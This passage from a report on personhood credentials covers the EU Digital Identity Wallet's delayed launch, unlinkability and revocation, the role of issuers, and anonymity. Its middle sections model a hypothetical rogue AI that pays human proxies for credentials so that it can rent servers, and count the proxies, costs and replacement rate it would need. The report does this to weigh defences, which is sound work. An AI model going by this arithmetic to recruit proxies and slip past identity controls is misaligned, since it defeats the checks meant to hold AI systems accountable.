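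### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

Governments are obvious issuers because they already keep records of who exists. The European Union's plan is a phone app that holds identity cards, driving licences and other documents. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that each member state must offer at least one wallet by 24 December 2026, and that certain private businesses must accept wallets a year later. People do not have to use a wallet, and those who do can share only the facts a service needs, such as being over 18, without giving a name or date of birth.

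Unlike a personhood credential, the wallet is based on the user's legal identity and can disclose it. This suits a cloud provider better, because it could receive a verified name for a large order without storing a passport scan. Companies can have wallets too, so a business customer could also identify itself this way.

Hardly any country appeared ready to launch its wallet in December 2026. El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported in October that only Italy, Greece and Denmark thought they could launch on time. Six countries had test versions, 17 were still developing theirs, and Bulgaria said it would be late. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that by 2 December a senior Latvian official expected practically no country to meet the deadline. Germany plans to release its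 app from January 2027.

Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* adds that the European Commission had not yet listed any national wallet as certified and that certification could take until late 2027. A company that has European customers but is not registered in a member state cannot sign up to receive proofs from the wallet. A foreign host without a European subsidiary would therefore need another identity check even after the launch.

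It is also uncertain whether the wallets will prevent tracking, as EU law requires. Desmarais, in *Europe's Digital Wallets May Be More Traceable Than Intended*, explains that a service checking a document also receives a digital signature and other identifiers. Two services that compare these records can tell that they dealt with the same person. The wallet could hold many copies of a document, each with a different signature, and use a new one every time. But an issuer that records who received which copies could still help connect them. Newer cryptography could solve the problem, but the law does not require it, and cryptographers disagree about whether governments should launch the wallets without it.

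### How many people a thousand accounts would need

An AI cannot enrol, so it needs people to lend or sell it their credentials. In this example, a rogue AI wants 1,000 accounts at companies that require one. If every person has a credential from each issuer, and every company accepts all the issuers, the number of people it needs is:

people = accounts ÷ (accounts allowed per credential × issuers × providers)

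The number of providers matters because a person's pseudonyms at different providers look unrelated. Each provider can count only its own accounts, so one person can reach the limit at every provider. The results in the table are rounded up.

| Accounts allowed per credential | One provider, one issuer | One provider, three issuers | 20 providers, three issuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
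| 10 | 100 | 34 | 2 |
| 3 | 334 | 112 | 6 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 334 | 17 |

A limit of one account raises the number of proxies a rogue AI needs from one to 1,000 in the strictest case, but only to 17 with three issuers and 20 providers. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers because a single one would have too much power over its users, and they accept that each person will then hold a few credentials. The table shows how much having several issuers, combined with unlinkable pseudonyms, helps a rogue AI that spreads its accounts across issuers and providers.

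Replacing banned proxies would be harder for the AI than paying them. At $150 each, 1,000 people would cost $150,000, less than a third of the cost of renting 1,000 eight-GPU servers for a day. If accounts last 20 days and bans apply to the pseudonym, the AI would lose 50 of its 1,000 accounts a day. In the strictest case, where each person can supply only one account, it would need 18,250 new people a year. With three issuers and 20 providers, each person could supply 60 accounts, so about 300 new people a year would be enough.

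Using more proxies also increases the risk of exposure. If each proxy has an independent 1 percent chance of going to the police, the chance that none does is 84 percent with 17 proxies and about one in 23,000 with 1,000.

The table counts accounts, but one account can hold many servers, so a provider would have to limit servers or spending as well.

### A ban without a name

Cloudflare says a system for controlling access to the web can have only two of three properties: "decentralized, anonymous, accountable." It says combining anonymity and accountability requires rules and enforcement, and that no widely deployed system yet offers both for the same party. Personhood credentials aim to offer both, but the accountability is limited. A service can ban a pseudonym, but the police do not get the name that a know-your-customer (KYC) check would give them.

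Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone harmed by an AI agent can sue the person behind it only if they can identify that person, and that a personhood credential alone is not enough to identify them. A proxy who risks losing an account has much less to fear than one who risks prison, so anonymous credentials would probably attract more proxies at a lower price.

KYC has a smaller advantage over an anonymous credential when the name it collects is false. In the Chapman case, the names employers had on file were those of identity theft victims. A provider that accepts an anonymous credential would also still have payment and connection records as leads.

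The choice therefore depends on what the company is selling. Adler and colleagues mention free trials and computing credits as things a community may want to limit to one per person. A personhood credential suits these well, because a rogue AI would need hundreds of people, instead of 1,000 email addresses, to get 1,000 free trials from one company. It suits an order for 1,000 servers less well, because the harm could be much greater and the buyer is probably a business.

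### What tighter controls cost in privacy

A service can limit how much each pseudonym may do in a day. This reveals little beyond what the service already knows about its customer, but a rogue AI could still use the full allowance at each of 20 providers. To enforce a shared limit, all 20 would need to recognise the same pseudonym, which would let them combine their records of the person's activity.

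Re-authentication requires the holder to prove that the credential is still theirs, perhaps with another face or iris scan. It would stop someone who had bought a credential outright and lost touch with the seller, but a paid proxy could keep passing the checks. Adler and colleagues warn that "authentication farms" could emerge, where people pass checks for bots. If 1,000 accounts each needed a one-minute check every day, the work would take about 17 hours. At $10 an hour, that would cost 17 cents per account, less than 1 percent of the $24 a day for model access. The same requirement for a million honest customers would take them nearly 17,000 hours a day in total, and their faces or irises would be scanned far more often.

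An expiry date limits how long a sold or stolen credential works, even if nobody notices the sale or theft. It also allows the issuer to keep less information for cancelling credentials, so it can be fairly good for privacy. However, holders have to enrol repeatedly. If credentials lasted a month and renewal took five minutes, each holder would spend an hour a year renewing, and people who had to travel to an office or an Orb would spend much longer.

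Revocation, in which the issuer cancels a credential before it expires, conflicts most directly with privacy. Because of unlinkability, a provider that catches a rogue AI knows only its local pseudonym. The provider can close the account, but it cannot tell the issuer which credential to cancel or warn other providers. In *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)*, Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD) identifies mandatory revocation as one of the main threats to unlinkability in the EU wallet. Privacy Pass, a simpler system of anonymous tokens that Cloudflare already uses billions of times a day, has a similar problem. If a user receives 100 tokens and misbehaves after spending one, nobody can cancel the other 99.

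Holders can still ask an issuer to cancel a credential they have lost. But if replacements are too easy to get, a person could sell one credential after another by reporting each as stolen. The issuer could also keep a sealed record linking each pseudonym to a name, which a court could order it to open. That would give the police a lead, but the system would no longer meet Adler and colleagues' requirement that the issuer and services cannot trace a holder even by working together. Users would have to trust every future government not to open the records for other reasons.

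### Who issues the credentials

An issuer can refuse people, favour certain services or create credentials for people who do not exist. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, whose statements might then look less credible than those of verified users. They also note that a cryptocurrency token, such as World's, can create complicated financial ties between an issuer and its users.

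Several competing issuers would reduce these dangers, but the system would then be only as strict as the least strict issuer that services accept. North Korea's government, which already places IT workers abroad under false names, could issue as many credentials as it wanted. Services would have to refuse credentials from such a government, and its honest citizens would lose access unless they could get credentials from another issuer.

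Unlinkability makes careless issuers harder to find. Cloudflare notes that websites using Privacy Pass have no way to report back on the quality of an issuer's tokens, which also makes it hard for new issuers to build a reputation. A service could count how many of each issuer's accounts it had banned and publish the totals without naming anyone. If 5 percent of one issuer's accounts were abusive and 0.1 percent of another's, other services would know which issuer to distrust.

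### Anonymous users and lawful agents

Supporters hope personhood credentials will protect anonymity by giving websites an alternative to passport checks. Adler and colleagues fear that, without them, institutions overwhelmed by AI-driven deception would tie people's online activity to their legal identities. Cloudflare also expects more websites to require accounts if they cannot control automated visitors another way.

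The same technology could make anonymous use rarer. Cloudflare wrote, "Infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." A website that asks for proof of humanity could later ask for age, nationality or a particular brand of phone. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026), experts who advised the German parliament on its wallet law warned of over-identification. Services may ask for identification they don't need because showing it becomes so easy.

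A voluntary credential can also become compulsory in practice. Adler and colleagues expect that people with trustworthy agents will verify them, which will make unverified agents look suspicious even though verification is optional. By the same reasoning, someone who avoids the credential out of fear of surveillance would look more like a bot.

Cloudflare proposes judging any such system by whether anyone in the world can still build their own device and browser and get access to the web. A web that accepted only World ID would be hard to reconcile with this test because everyone would first have to visit an Orb, although the project has published the Orb's design. Laws could help by requiring services to accept credentials from several issuers and to offer an alternative for people without one.

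Strict proof of humanity would also block useful software. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between a person who books concert tickets and an AI assistant that books them for that person. Large companies can sign their automated requests so that websites know where the traffic comes from, as OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already do. A small developer could instead link an agent to a personhood credential, but would face the same limits that hinder a rogue AI. An engineer who runs 500 agents for an employer could not vouch for them all under a limit of three per person, and should not have to borrow colleagues' credentials. The employer would need a way to identify itself as the responsible company, with a limit suited to its business.
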